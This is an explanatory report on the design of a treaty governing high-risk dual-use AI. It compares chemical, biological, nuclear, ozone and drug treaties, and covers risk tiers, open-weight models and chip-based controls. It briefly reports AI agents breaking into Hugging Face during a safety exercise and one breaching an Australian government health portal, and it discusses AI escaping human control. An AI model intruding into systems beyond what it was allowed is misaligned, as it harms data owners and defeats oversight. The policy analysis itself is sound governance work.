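# Design features of a treaty on high-risk dual-use AI

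## The purpose of a treaty on high-risk AI and the six features proposed for one

A treaty on high-risk AI would be a binding agreement among states on how they and the companies on their territory may build, test and release the most dangerous AI systems. No such treaty exists. "High-risk AI" here means AI systems whose misuse or escape from human control could cause mass harm across borders. The European Union's AI Act applies the same term to a different and much wider class, which includes software that sorts job applications.

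Most of the concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Developers train them on thousands of specialised processors called AI chips, and the enormous number of arithmetic operations this takes is called the training compute. Training produces a very large set of learned numbers, the weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. These models are dual-use, meaning that they have both beneficial and harmful uses. The same model may help one user find a medicine and another a poison. Export-control law often uses the term more narrowly, for items with both civilian and military uses.

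States have a reason to act together because AI can cause harm outside the country where its developer works. In July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. The agents used models from the American company OpenAI. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Australia has little say over how an American company tests its agents in the United States.

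Competition is another reason for a treaty. Precautions take time and money, so a developer that adopts them fears losing to one that does not, and governments have the same fear about their rivals. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, argues that uniform rules would ease this fear because each competitor could expect the others to comply. Llerena adds that a rogue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities comparable to or beyond human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, would threaten every state no matter who built it first.

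That last argument persuades a government only to the extent that it believes in the danger. A government that thinks loss of control is unlikely, and expects a lasting advantage from being first, would do best under rules that bind only its rivals. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, cited by VOA, describes a milder version of this problem. He says that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks. The argument from competition also depends on verification, the ways in which states or a treaty body check that others keep their obligations, because a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure a nervous competitor.

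### How states make treaties, and five precedents

Diplomats negotiate a treaty's text and governments sign it, but signing usually does not bind a state to the treaty's obligations. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty through its own constitutional procedure. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and from then on it binds only the states that have ratified it, called its parties. Parties can often withdraw. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires only three months' notice.

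Changing a treaty is slow too, because an amendment normally needs ratification, and it often binds only the parties that ratify it. Drafters therefore tend to put the details they expect to change into annexes, the lists and technical rules at the back, which the parties can often revise by a simpler procedure. If the main text of an AI treaty set the amount of training compute above which the rules apply, every revision might have to go through dozens of parliaments, whereas the parties could change a figure in an annex at a regular meeting. A protocol is a further treaty that builds on an earlier one, and states join it separately. A "treaty regime" is the treaty together with the bodies, procedures and later decisions that carry it out.

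Five existing regimes provide most of the relevant experience. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans any toxic chemical that its holder intends as a weapon. Lawyers call a ban based on purpose rather than a list a "general purpose criterion". The CWC also lists chemicals in three "schedules" with different rules, and has an organisation in The Hague that inspects chemical plants.

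The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans germs and toxins by a similar criterion but has no inspection body. A party that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, all parties except five recognised nuclear powers renounce nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which predates the treaty, inspects these countries' nuclear facilities and checks their accounts of nuclear material.

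The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out substances that destroy the ozone layer, many of them once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its annexes group the substances and set different requirements for each group, and a fund helps developing countries comply.

The three drug conventions, of 1961, 1971 and 1988, permit medical and scientific use of drugs while suppressing the illicit trade. The first two sort drugs into four schedules, and the third sorts the chemicals used to make drugs into two tables. Each schedule is a risk tier, a class of items under the same rules because they carry a similar risk. The World Health Organization assesses the drugs, and a commission of 53 states decides which schedule each drug belongs in.

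### Llerena's six features

Stephan Llerena, a recent law graduate, wrote his article as a summer research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and dated it 9 September 2023. He sets two objectives for a global regime. The first is safety, which means maintaining and enforcing protective measures, chiefly against the alignment problem, the difficulty of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. The second is accountability for the major actors who work with or towards high-risk AI, so that they cannot easily misuse it. For accountability, he examines mechanisms for transparency, oversight, complaints and enforcement.

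The six features belong to the part on safety. Llerena calls them "ideal characteristics"; desiderata is another common name for such a list.

1. The treaty governs a dual-use technology. AI can both help and harm, so the useful models are regimes that have faced the same difficulty. Llerena uses the wider sense of the term and counts military use as harmful and civilian use as largely beneficial.
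2. The scope follows risk, with items or activities in tiers and the strictest rules for the most dangerous. Llerena doubts that one legal definition could single out dangerous AI. A broad definition would also cover harmless older models such as GPT-3, which would waste the limited resources of regulators and provoke resistance from companies.
3. The treaty provides safety measures, meaning requirements or procedures that reduce the specific risk it addresses. This follows directly from the first objective. Llerena's own examples for AI include licences for training or release, and red teaming, in which outside experts search a model for hazards.
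4. Experts and other interested groups drive the process, the rules can change rapidly, and technical knowledge informs them. Llerena takes these three points from a 2023 paper on frontier regulation by Markus Anderljung and other AI specialists. The case for speed is that models can show abilities nobody foresaw.
5. The treaty has a record of producing its intended effects. Llerena relies here on a meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, who found that most kinds of treaty had mostly failed to do so, and he warns against giving this feature too much weight.
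6. There is an enforcement mechanism: a specific sanction or consequence that a court, committee, secretariat or other legal authority can impose for a breach. Treaties with such mechanisms were among the exceptions in the meta-analysis. Llerena lists enforcement separately so as to cover treaties which that study may have missed.

The six features do not include verification, which is a notable omission because the argument from competition depends heavily on it. Llerena discusses transparency and oversight under accountability instead.

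He then assesses eleven treaties against the features, and the table below condenses his results. In the column on experts, the three answers cover expert-driven process, rapid change and technical grounding, in that order. "Mixed" means the studies he used disagree, and a dash means he found no studies.

| Treaty | Dual-use | Risk tiers | Safety measures | Experts | Intended effects | Enforcement |
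|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs (1961) | yes | yes | yes | yes / yes / yes | – | yes |
| Convention on Psychotropic Substances (1971) | yes | yes | yes | yes / no / yes | – | yes |
| Convention against Illicit Traffic in drugs (1988) | yes | yes | yes | yes / no / no | – | yes |
| Montreal Protocol | yes | yes | yes | yes / no / yes | yes | yes |
| Cartagena Protocol (modified organisms) | yes | no | yes | yes / no / yes | – | yes |
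| BWC | yes | no | yes | no / no / no | no | no |
| NPT | yes | no | yes | no / no / no | mixed | no |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | yes | no | yes | yes / no / yes | – | no |
| CITES (trade in endangered species) | no | yes | yes | yes / no / yes | mixed | yes |
| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | no | yes | yes | yes / no / yes | no | yes |
| Bern Convention (European wildlife) | no | yes | yes | yes / no / yes | – | yes |

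All eleven treaties are rated yes for safety measures, so that column doesn't help identify which ones are good models for an AI treaty. Only the Single Convention is rated yes for rapid change. Among the treaties for which Llerena found any evidence of effects, the Montreal Protocol has the best ratings. The BWC and the NPT, which cover the subjects closest to the mass harm that people fear from AI, have the weakest.

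None of this is strong evidence on its own. Llerena calls the table a preliminary analysis, and the article is visibly a draft that still contains bracketed reminders to add citations, including one for a source on what GPT-3 could do. The marks also record only whether a clause exists, not whether anyone uses it. CITES is marked yes for enforcement because a dispute can go to arbitration if both sides consent. The NPT is marked no, although the IAEA's statute allows the suspension of a member's rights and Llerena's definition of enforcement includes authorities that the treaty itself did not create. Another lawyer could reasonably fill in several cells differently.

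The larger problem is that the comparison omits the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which belongs in any serious test of the six features. The CWC governs materials that civilian industry also needs, sorts chemicals into schedules, provides for inspections and allows its parties to suspend the rights of a state that breaks the rules. By Llerena's method, it would get a yes for dual-use, risk tiers, safety measures and enforcement, far more yeses than any weapons treaty in the comparison got.

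### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, has a different purpose. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, opened it for signature in September 2024. It excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, which leaves out much of a frontier model's development.

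A proposal closer to Llerena's came in September 2026, when 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. According to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, the leaders want companies to publish their safety protocols and back them with compulsory tests and outside reviews. They want governments to agree on shared standards and tell each other about serious incidents. They also want the UN to consider a body modelled on the IAEA that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The proposal includes safety measures, verification and something like risk tiers, but the column mentions no sanction for a state that fails to comply.

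The Call is a non-binding declaration. Its signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, but not the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea or the United Kingdom. The absence of the United States and China is the most damaging. China is the only country besides the United States with genuine frontier capability, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, and developers across Asia, Africa and Latin America already build on Chinese models with public weights. Rules for Western developers alone would not cover those models.

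The United States openly opposes any centralised international control of AI. The Indian Express reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected it at the Security Council, where the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned of danger to humanity as a whole. Days later, President Trump presented a voluntary accord with American companies.

The US government has, however, been willing to talk with China. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. They did not define an incident. The Tribune compares the channel with the Cold War hotline of 1963, which worked because both sides understood what a nuclear incident looked like. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology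 policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Even a modest channel therefore requires some national regulation.

The November deadline coincided with a regional summit in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the 19th. The Chinese account of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. It remained unclear what the incident channel would cover and how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Three days before the meeting, the US government had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures.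 At the summit, Trump spoke against global rules that he said could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. He did not say what they would contain, when they would start or how they would apply, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That principle concerns the use of weapons and would not restrict the training or release of a frontier model.

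Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The meeting gave little reason to doubt him, though that could change if negotiators turn the joint guardrails into a written text. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

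## Dual-use technology and which treaties are fair comparisons

The first of Llerena's six features, a fit with dual-use technology, determines which treaties are worth studying. "Dual-use" has two senses, which suggest different treaties for comparison. The narrower sense, having both civilian and military uses, is usual in export control. Harris, Acton and Lin quote European and American trade regulations that define the term this way in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate their export controls on arms and sensitive goods, uses the same definition, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*.

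The broader sense of "dual-use", which covers beneficial and harmful use, comes from biology. It arose after 2001, when researchers in Australia accidentally created an extremely lethal poxvirus, according to *Limits of Dual Use* in Issues in Science and Technology. The distinction between civilian and military work did not capture why that result was worrying. Harris and colleagues cite a 2004 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that contrasted "human betterment" with bioterrorism, and a later University of Maryland proposal that also counted accidental harm. Including accidents matters for AI because a model that escaped its developer's control could do great damage without anyone misusing it.

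Eight of the eleven treaties that Llerena compares concern a dual-use technology in the broader sense, but only three clearly do in the narrow sense: the BWC, the NPT and the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Drugs, refrigerants and modified crops have some military uses, but the treaties on them were not written to restrain armies. The excluded treaties include the two with the most favourable ratings, the Montreal Protocol and the Single Convention on drugs. Llerena finds neither risk tiers nor enforcement in the three that remain. A drafter using the narrow sense could easily conclude that treaties cannot govern dual-use technology, unless she adds the CWC, which qualifies in both senses.

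The broader sense suits a treaty on high-risk AI better, since the treaty aims to prevent mass harm whoever causes it. Llerena's shortcut of treating military use as the harmful kind is less convincing, because weapons treaties do not draw the line there. The BWC allows work on protection against germ weapons, much of it done by armies, and the CWC allows military uses of chemicals that do not depend on their toxicity. Also, no major power is likely to sign a treaty that treats all military AI as harmful.

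The narrow sense still helps predict how governments will behave. They are reluctant to let foreigners inspect anything that matters to their armed forces. The Montreal Protocol on ozone largely avoided this problem, which is a reason for caution about using it as a model, however good its record.

### Banning a purpose

The CWC and the BWC both deal with dual use through a general purpose criterion, which makes legality depend on intended use. Article II of the CWC counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but becomes a chemical weapon when someone puts it in a bomb.

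Article I of the BWC bans germs and toxins whose types and quantities have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, so a vaccine maker can keep a dangerous germ as long as the type and amount make sense for its work.

A ban based on purpose also continues to apply as technology changes. A list of forbidden pathogens would need revision every time someone engineered a new one. Bijl, Cürük and Ding point out in *The INTENT Framework* that the BWC already covers pathogens that AI might design, because the ban depends on purpose rather than technique.

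The drawback of a ban based on purpose is that somebody has to establish the purpose, and an inspector cannot tell from a stockpile's size alone what its owner means to do with it. The wording on types and quantities helps, since a stock far larger than any plausible business needs is evidence of a banned purpose, but a small stock of a germ may be enough to grow a large one. Bijl and colleagues regard the difficulty of proving intent, and the resulting lack of verification, as the critical weakness of the BWC. They also describe how the broad definition leaves room for disputes. In 1996, Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and the parties could not agree whether insects counted as biological weapons. In 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine hosted American-backed weapons programmes, and other governments dismissed this as disinformation.

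Bijl and colleagues propose that auditors score laboratories on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and openness. A very bad score could trigger an investigation without proof of hostile intent. This would at least expose careless laboratories, but it would also blur the line between carelessness and a deliberate violation, as they acknowledge. The BWC also has no trained auditors to do the scoring.

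For AI, a general purpose criterion would be weaker still. The test of quantity has almost no meaning for model weights, because a single copy can serve any number of purposes and its owner can make more at will. The test of type is only slightly more useful, since nearly everything a general-purpose model can do has a peaceful justification. Both defenders and attackers, for instance, need skill at finding flaws in software. A ban on hostile purposes would also not cover a well-meaning company that loses control of its model.

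Little may separate a peaceful use of AI from a hostile one. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that researchers could redirect a medical tool towards poisons by changing its objective, with no new laboratory and no suspicious purchase for an inspector to notice. Their AI model for discovering drugs normally penalised toxic molecules. When they reversed the penalty, it proposed 40,000 candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including nerve agents. *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (Ploughshares Monitor, 2023) calls these suggestions "blueprints", which is too strong. The researchers made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not show how many would be as poisonous as predicted, whether anyone could produce them, or whether an amateur could build a weapon. The article also notes that existing controls on chemical weapons would limit or prevent some of that work.

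### Four properties of a controllable technology

Treaties on chemicals, germs and nuclear material have worked very differently, partly because they control such different things. Four properties matter most for an analogy with AI: whether the dangerous item is physical, whether people can copy it, how many actors hold it, and whether an outsider can tell hostile work from peaceful work.

The most developed theory of that last property, which it calls distinguishability, is in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who use "dual-use" in the narrow sense. When military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, states need more information to detect cheating, usually through better intelligence or intrusive inspections. How much an inspection would reveal about other activities depends on integration, the extent to which armed forces and the economy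 use the technology. If a technology is widely used, inspectors who come to check one thing will see many others. Low distinguishability combined with high integration produces a "dead zone", in which states need intrusive inspections but won't allow them because they would reveal too much.

Rockets show why it matters whether military and civilian uses of a technology can be told apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States therefore wanted on-site inspections, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two governments agreed to limit missiles. Military and civilian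 uses of satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armed forces and commercial users depended on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into periods to make 29 cases. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, so inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's other forces. That helps explain why states accepted IAEA inspections. Biotechnology since 1953 falls in the dead zone because its military and civilian uses are also hard to tell apart and it has many of them. As the theory predicts, the BWC has no inspectors.

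The theory's ratings alone cannot explain the chemical case, however. Vaynman and Volpe rate chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same (low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration), yet they place only biotechnology in the dead zone, and the CWC has an intrusive inspection system. Politics explains part of the difference. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds the theory helpful, noting that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, but adds that negotiations on BWC inspections also failed over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls.

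Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Their choice of cases weakens that forecast, because they studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They deliberately left out components, supporting technologies and means of production, which is where much of AI belongs. They say that most of these excluded technologies would be hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and that states have never agreed to limit them. But they also say that states had little to gain from restraint in those cases, which may not be true of AI.

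The theory's other weakness is its assumption that inspectors must distinguish military from civilian activity. They would not need to if a treaty applied the same safety rules to every very large training run, whatever its purpose. But they would still have to enter data centres full of commercial and perhaps military secrets, so the disclosure problem would remain as severe as Vaynman and Volpe expect.

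The table below applies the four properties to the main items in the chemical, biological and nuclear treaties and to two components of AI.

| Item | Physical? | Can people copy it? | Who holds it? | Does hostile work look different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve-agent precursors | yes | no, each batch needs ingredients and a plant | chemical companies in many countries | rarely, since many have commercial uses |
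| Pathogens | yes, but microscopic | yes, a small sample grows | hospitals, universities, companies and governments | rarely, since vaccine makers use similar equipment |
| Enriched uranium | yes | no, every kilogram takes fresh enrichment | few states and companies | not from outside, but inspectors can measure it |
| AI chips | yes | no, very few factories can make the best ones | many companies and universities, though few have thousands | hardly at all, since data centres look alike |
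| Model weights | no | yes, perfectly and at almost no cost | the developer alone, or anyone after publication | not in the weights themselves |

Uranium has a relatively good treaty record because it is a physical material, nobody can duplicate it, and few organisations have it. It has this record even though a plant that enriches fuel for power stations can also enrich material for a bomb, and nobody can tell from a satellite photograph which it is doing. AI chips share the first two advantages. Model weights share none of them once they are public, which makes them more like pathogens. They are arguably even harder to control, because copying a file doesn't take the laboratory and skill needed to grow a pathogen.

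The number of holders also affects what a treaty among states can achieve. Harris and colleagues observe that deterrence has helped prevent nuclear war but works much less well against biological and digital attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The attackers can be companies, criminals or individuals, whom a treaty can bind only indirectly, by obliging each party to regulate them under its own law.

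### The hard case of open-weight models

An open-weight model is a model whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download. Before publication, a government carrying out a treaty can require the company to guard the weights, watch for dangerous use and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once the weights are published, copies may be on thousands of private computers in countries that never joined the treaty, and no one can recall them. Llerena notes that outsiders can then train the model further for harmful purposes.

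Current export controls are poorly suited to high-risk AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU's dual-use regulation both cover some software but exempt whatever is "generally available to the public", according to the Centre for Future Generations. This exemption makes sense for ordinary programs, since there is little point in licensing the export of something anyone can download. But it would also release a dangerous model from the controls once it was published, when it would be hardest to contain. To have much effect, a treaty would have to apply its rules before a model is published.

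How urgent this is depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If the lag were one year and the parties restricted a dangerous ability in closed models in December 2026, a freely downloadable model would have the same ability by December 2027, unless the treaty also bound the developers who publish their models. The restriction would still leave a year to repair vulnerable software or strengthen checks on laboratory orders. But the lag depends on what developers choose to release, so a single company could shorten it immediately by publishing its best model.

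Open-weight models also have benefits. Researchers can examine them directly, and developers in poorer countries can build on them without paying an American company or asking its permission. A treaty that banned all publication of model weights would lose those benefits to stop the minority of releases that are dangerous, and countries whose developers rely on open weights would have little reason to join.

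### Where controls could apply

If weights are hard to control, a treaty can try to regulate an earlier or later stage of a model's life. *International law and advanced AI* (Baker, 2024) identifies three places where binding rules might apply.

Rules on uses would prohibit or restrict particular applications, as the EU's AI Act does. This is the simplest approach and the closest to the general purpose criterion. The parties could extend the rules to more uses as new dangers appeared. But as Baker says, this approach deals mainly with deliberate misuse. A rule might keep AI out of nuclear command systems, but it would not help if a model malfunctioned or escaped control in a use that the treaty allowed.

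Rules on development would apply before anyone uses the model. Baker's examples include security requirements to prevent the theft of weights, compulsory tests before release, and a duty to notify other parties, or even obtain their approval, before a large training run begins. These rules could address both misuse and loss of control. They need a threshold that exempts small models, which pose little risk, and the parties would have to update that threshold. Such rules have few precedents, and none of the three main weapons treaties requires a party to ask an international body for permission before starting a civilian research project.

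Rules on industrial inputs would apply a step earlier, to what developers need to train a model. The main inputs are data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information and spread easily, so Baker concentrates on the chips that provide computing power. Chips can be counted, traced and withheld, and a handful of companies dominate their production. According to Llerena, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines needed to make them. Parties could deny chips to a state that broke the treaty or refused to join it.

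Baker finds precedents for this in export-control clubs such as COCOM, through which Western states coordinated their embargo on the Soviet bloc. But COCOM was one alliance's means of restricting its rival, and China has reason to see American chip controls the same way. In November it threatened countermeasures after the United States moved against Chinese use of AI chips abroad, which suggests that it does see them this way. Chip controls could support a treaty that China had helped to write, but they would probably not persuade China to join a treaty written without it.

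### The dispute over the nuclear model

Proposals for an AI treaty often use the IAEA as a model, as the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models did in September. Nuclear policy specialists have objected to the comparison since at least June 2023, when Ian Stewart published "Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Llerena cites the article as an example of nuclear experts warning that AI and nuclear technology differ.

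The objection rests on the properties in the table. IAEA inspectors compare a country's records with the nuclear material they find, which works because uranium does not multiply and a bomb needs a substantial amount of it. An AI model contains no such material for an inspector to weigh. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the United States and China made a "category error" in 2025 by treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the contest over it as an industrial competition for computing power, chip factories and talent.

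James Lewis, in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), doubts that AI will ever need its own treaty. He argues that AI is not a weapon, so governments should amend the agreements on the weapons it might help to build. He adds that controls on missile exports depend on clear figures for range and payload, and that nobody understands AI well enough yet to set thresholds that would last.

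Lewis's proposal has the advantage of using existing institutions. But the BWC, his main example, has no inspectors, and adding AI to its text would not change that. An amended weapons treaty also would not cover a model that caused mass harm when nobody had intended to build a weapon. His objection to thresholds is harder to answer, though it applies more to a fixed threshold than to one the parties can revise.

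The usual reply to the broader objection is that chips, unlike models, are physical. An agency could count large collections of chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium, and leave the models to other rules. The National Institute for Public Policy's own description gives this reply some support, since computing power and chip factories are things that inspectors can count. The nuclear analogy would then apply to one part of AI, a more modest claim than the phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests.

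Even this version has limits. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs enriched uranium, but AI chips have many ordinary uses. The Centre for Future Generations notes that several American universities had between 100 and 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research, and considers it an overreaction to treat every chip as a security concern. It prefers to monitor where chips accumulate and how they are used. When the Centre wrote in 2024, chips lacked features for verifying their location or switching them off remotely. Developers can also rent computing power over the internet, so the chips may belong to a different company, in a different country, from the one training the model.

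Counting chips is also much less effective once a model has been trained. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so an agency that watched only the largest data centres could miss a stolen or published model running elsewhere.

Progress in algorithms causes a slower problem. Llerena quotes 2023 testimony to the US Senate in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. At that rate, a model that took 16,000 chips to train would take 1,000 of the same chips four years later. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like that. To control the same models, the parties would have to keep lowering their threshold, and each reduction would bring more universities and ordinary companies under inspection.

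## Risk-based scope and the choice of which AI to cover

To set which AI a treaty covers, drafters can define a term such as "general-purpose AI" and apply the same rules to everything that fits, or they can sort systems into risk tiers and attach heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. Each tier also needs a definition, but a treaty with only one definition depends entirely on getting it right, whereas a badly drawn tier puts some systems under rules that are too strict or too lax and leaves the rest of the treaty intact.

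Existing treaties set their scope by definition, by list, or by both. Llerena gives the IAEA's statute as an example of scope by definition. The 1971 drug convention uses lists, defining a psychotropic substance as anything in its schedules. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste combines lists with characteristics that the waste must have. A list alone would suit AI badly because developers release new models every few weeks and users alter the published ones. An AI treaty therefore has to define its tiers by some general criterion.

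### Why definitions of AI cover too much

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) derives six requirements for a legal definition from European and American law. A definition must not cover cases that the law's purpose gives no reason to regulate (over-inclusiveness) or omit cases that need regulation (under-inclusiveness). It must be precise enough to settle whether a particular case falls under it, and people without expert knowledge should, at least in principle, be able to understand it. It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have. It should also be flexible enough to accommodate technical progress.

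These are requirements of domestic law, under which an American court can strike down a vague statute. No court does that to a treaty, but the requirements still matter because each party has to turn its treaty obligations into national rules that bind companies.

Schuett finds existing definitions of AI far too broad and too vague. If AI means any system that can achieve goals in the world, a chess program qualifies. The same definition arguably excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, even though such a car clearly needs regulation.

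Narrower terms have the same problem. A November 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act defined a "general purpose AI system" as one "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising speech, answering questions or translating. Llerena applied Schuett's requirements to this definition and judged it precise, understandable, flexible and not greatly under-inclusive. However, it is over-inclusive because it covers even GPT-3. Llerena is arguably too generous about the other requirements, since a company could try to escape the definition by declaring a narrower intended purpose, and "generally applicable" has no obvious boundary.

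The EU's final AI Act of 2024 describes general-purpose models in broad terms. In July 2025, the European Commission issued guidelines that added a numerical threshold. Under these guidelines, training compute above 10²³ arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) is one sign that a model able to generate text, speech, images or video is general-purpose.

### How the chemical weapons schedules work

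The CWC defines what is illegal through its general purpose criterion and uses three tiers of chemicals, called schedules, to determine what inspectors check. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Annex on Chemicals* published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A poison that appears in no schedule is therefore still illegal as a weapon. This mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that the schedules did not yet include. The parties added Novichok agents in 2019, the first change to the schedules.

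The criteria for the schedules are how dangerous a chemical is and how much legitimate industry needs it. A chemical with little or no peaceful use is a candidate for Schedule 1 if a state has developed or used it as a weapon, if it closely resembles a chemical already there, or if it is the last ingredient needed to make one. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 chemicals may also have served as weapons, but industry may produce them in bulk.

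| | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | sarin, a nerve agent | thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | phosgene, used in making plastics |
| Declaration required | for all production sites except laboratories making under 100 g a year | above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | above 30 tonnes a year |
| Routine inspection | at all declared sites | above ten times the declaration amount | above 200 tonnes a year, at sites chosen at random |
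| Length of an inspection | set by an agreement for each site | up to 96 hours | up to 24 hours |
| Trade with non-parties | banned | banned since 2000 | allowed with a certificate of the final use |

The rules for Schedule 1 come close to a ban. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification, Part VI*, a party may hold these chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons, and no more than one tonne in total. Apart from small amounts, it must make them at a single facility, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. It must tell the OPCW about a new facility at least 180 days before operations begin. Inspectors monitor the site through visits and with their own instruments.

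For Schedule 2, Part VII of the same annex requires inspectors to check that a plant is not secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals or diverting its products. They decide how often to return based partly on how toxic the chemicals are and how easily the plant could switch to making weapons. Under Part VIII, which covers Schedule 3, a computer program picks sites at random, and the number of inspections each country receives in a year is limited. Closer supervision is unrealistic because the amounts involved are so large. When the OPCW (2022) revised its reporting forms, it allowed states to give national totals for these chemicals in thousands of tonnes.

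The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a residual class for plants that make unlisted chemicals but could be converted to make more dangerous ones. This reduces the risk that its schedules leave out something important. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, a site must declare itself if it synthesises more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. The threshold falls to 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

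The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules work because most of the deadliest chemicals have few peaceful uses. A deadly chemical that industry needs can be placed under lighter controls. Phosgene caused a large share of the gas deaths in the First World War, yet it is in the least restrictive schedule because the plastics industry uses so much of it. With AI, this conflict between danger and commercial value would be the norm, since the most capable models are also the most valuable commercially. If an AI treaty copied the chemical criteria, its strictest tier would be empty, because every frontier model has substantial peaceful uses. The treaty would have to classify models by danger alone, even though its heaviest duties would then fall on the industry's best products.

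The BWC, by contrast, has no tiers, so the treaty itself does not distinguish between a laboratory that keeps smallpox and one that keeps a mild cold virus. The lack of tiers is probably more a result of the treaty's weakness than a cause of it, since inspectors use tiers to decide where to look first and the BWC has no inspectors.

The grouped annexes of the Montreal Protocol offer a second model. They exclude a substance once it is inside a manufactured product such as a refrigerator. Each substance in a group has a number for how much ozone it destroys, and the parties multiply its quantity by that number. For example, a tonne of the fire-extinguishing gas halon-1301 counts more than three times as much as a tonne of halon-1211, which is also used to put out fires. This avoids what Llerena calls "needlessly sharp cliffs" between tiers, where a tiny difference changes all the rules. AI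 has no equivalent number, though training compute comes closest.

### Tiers based on training compute

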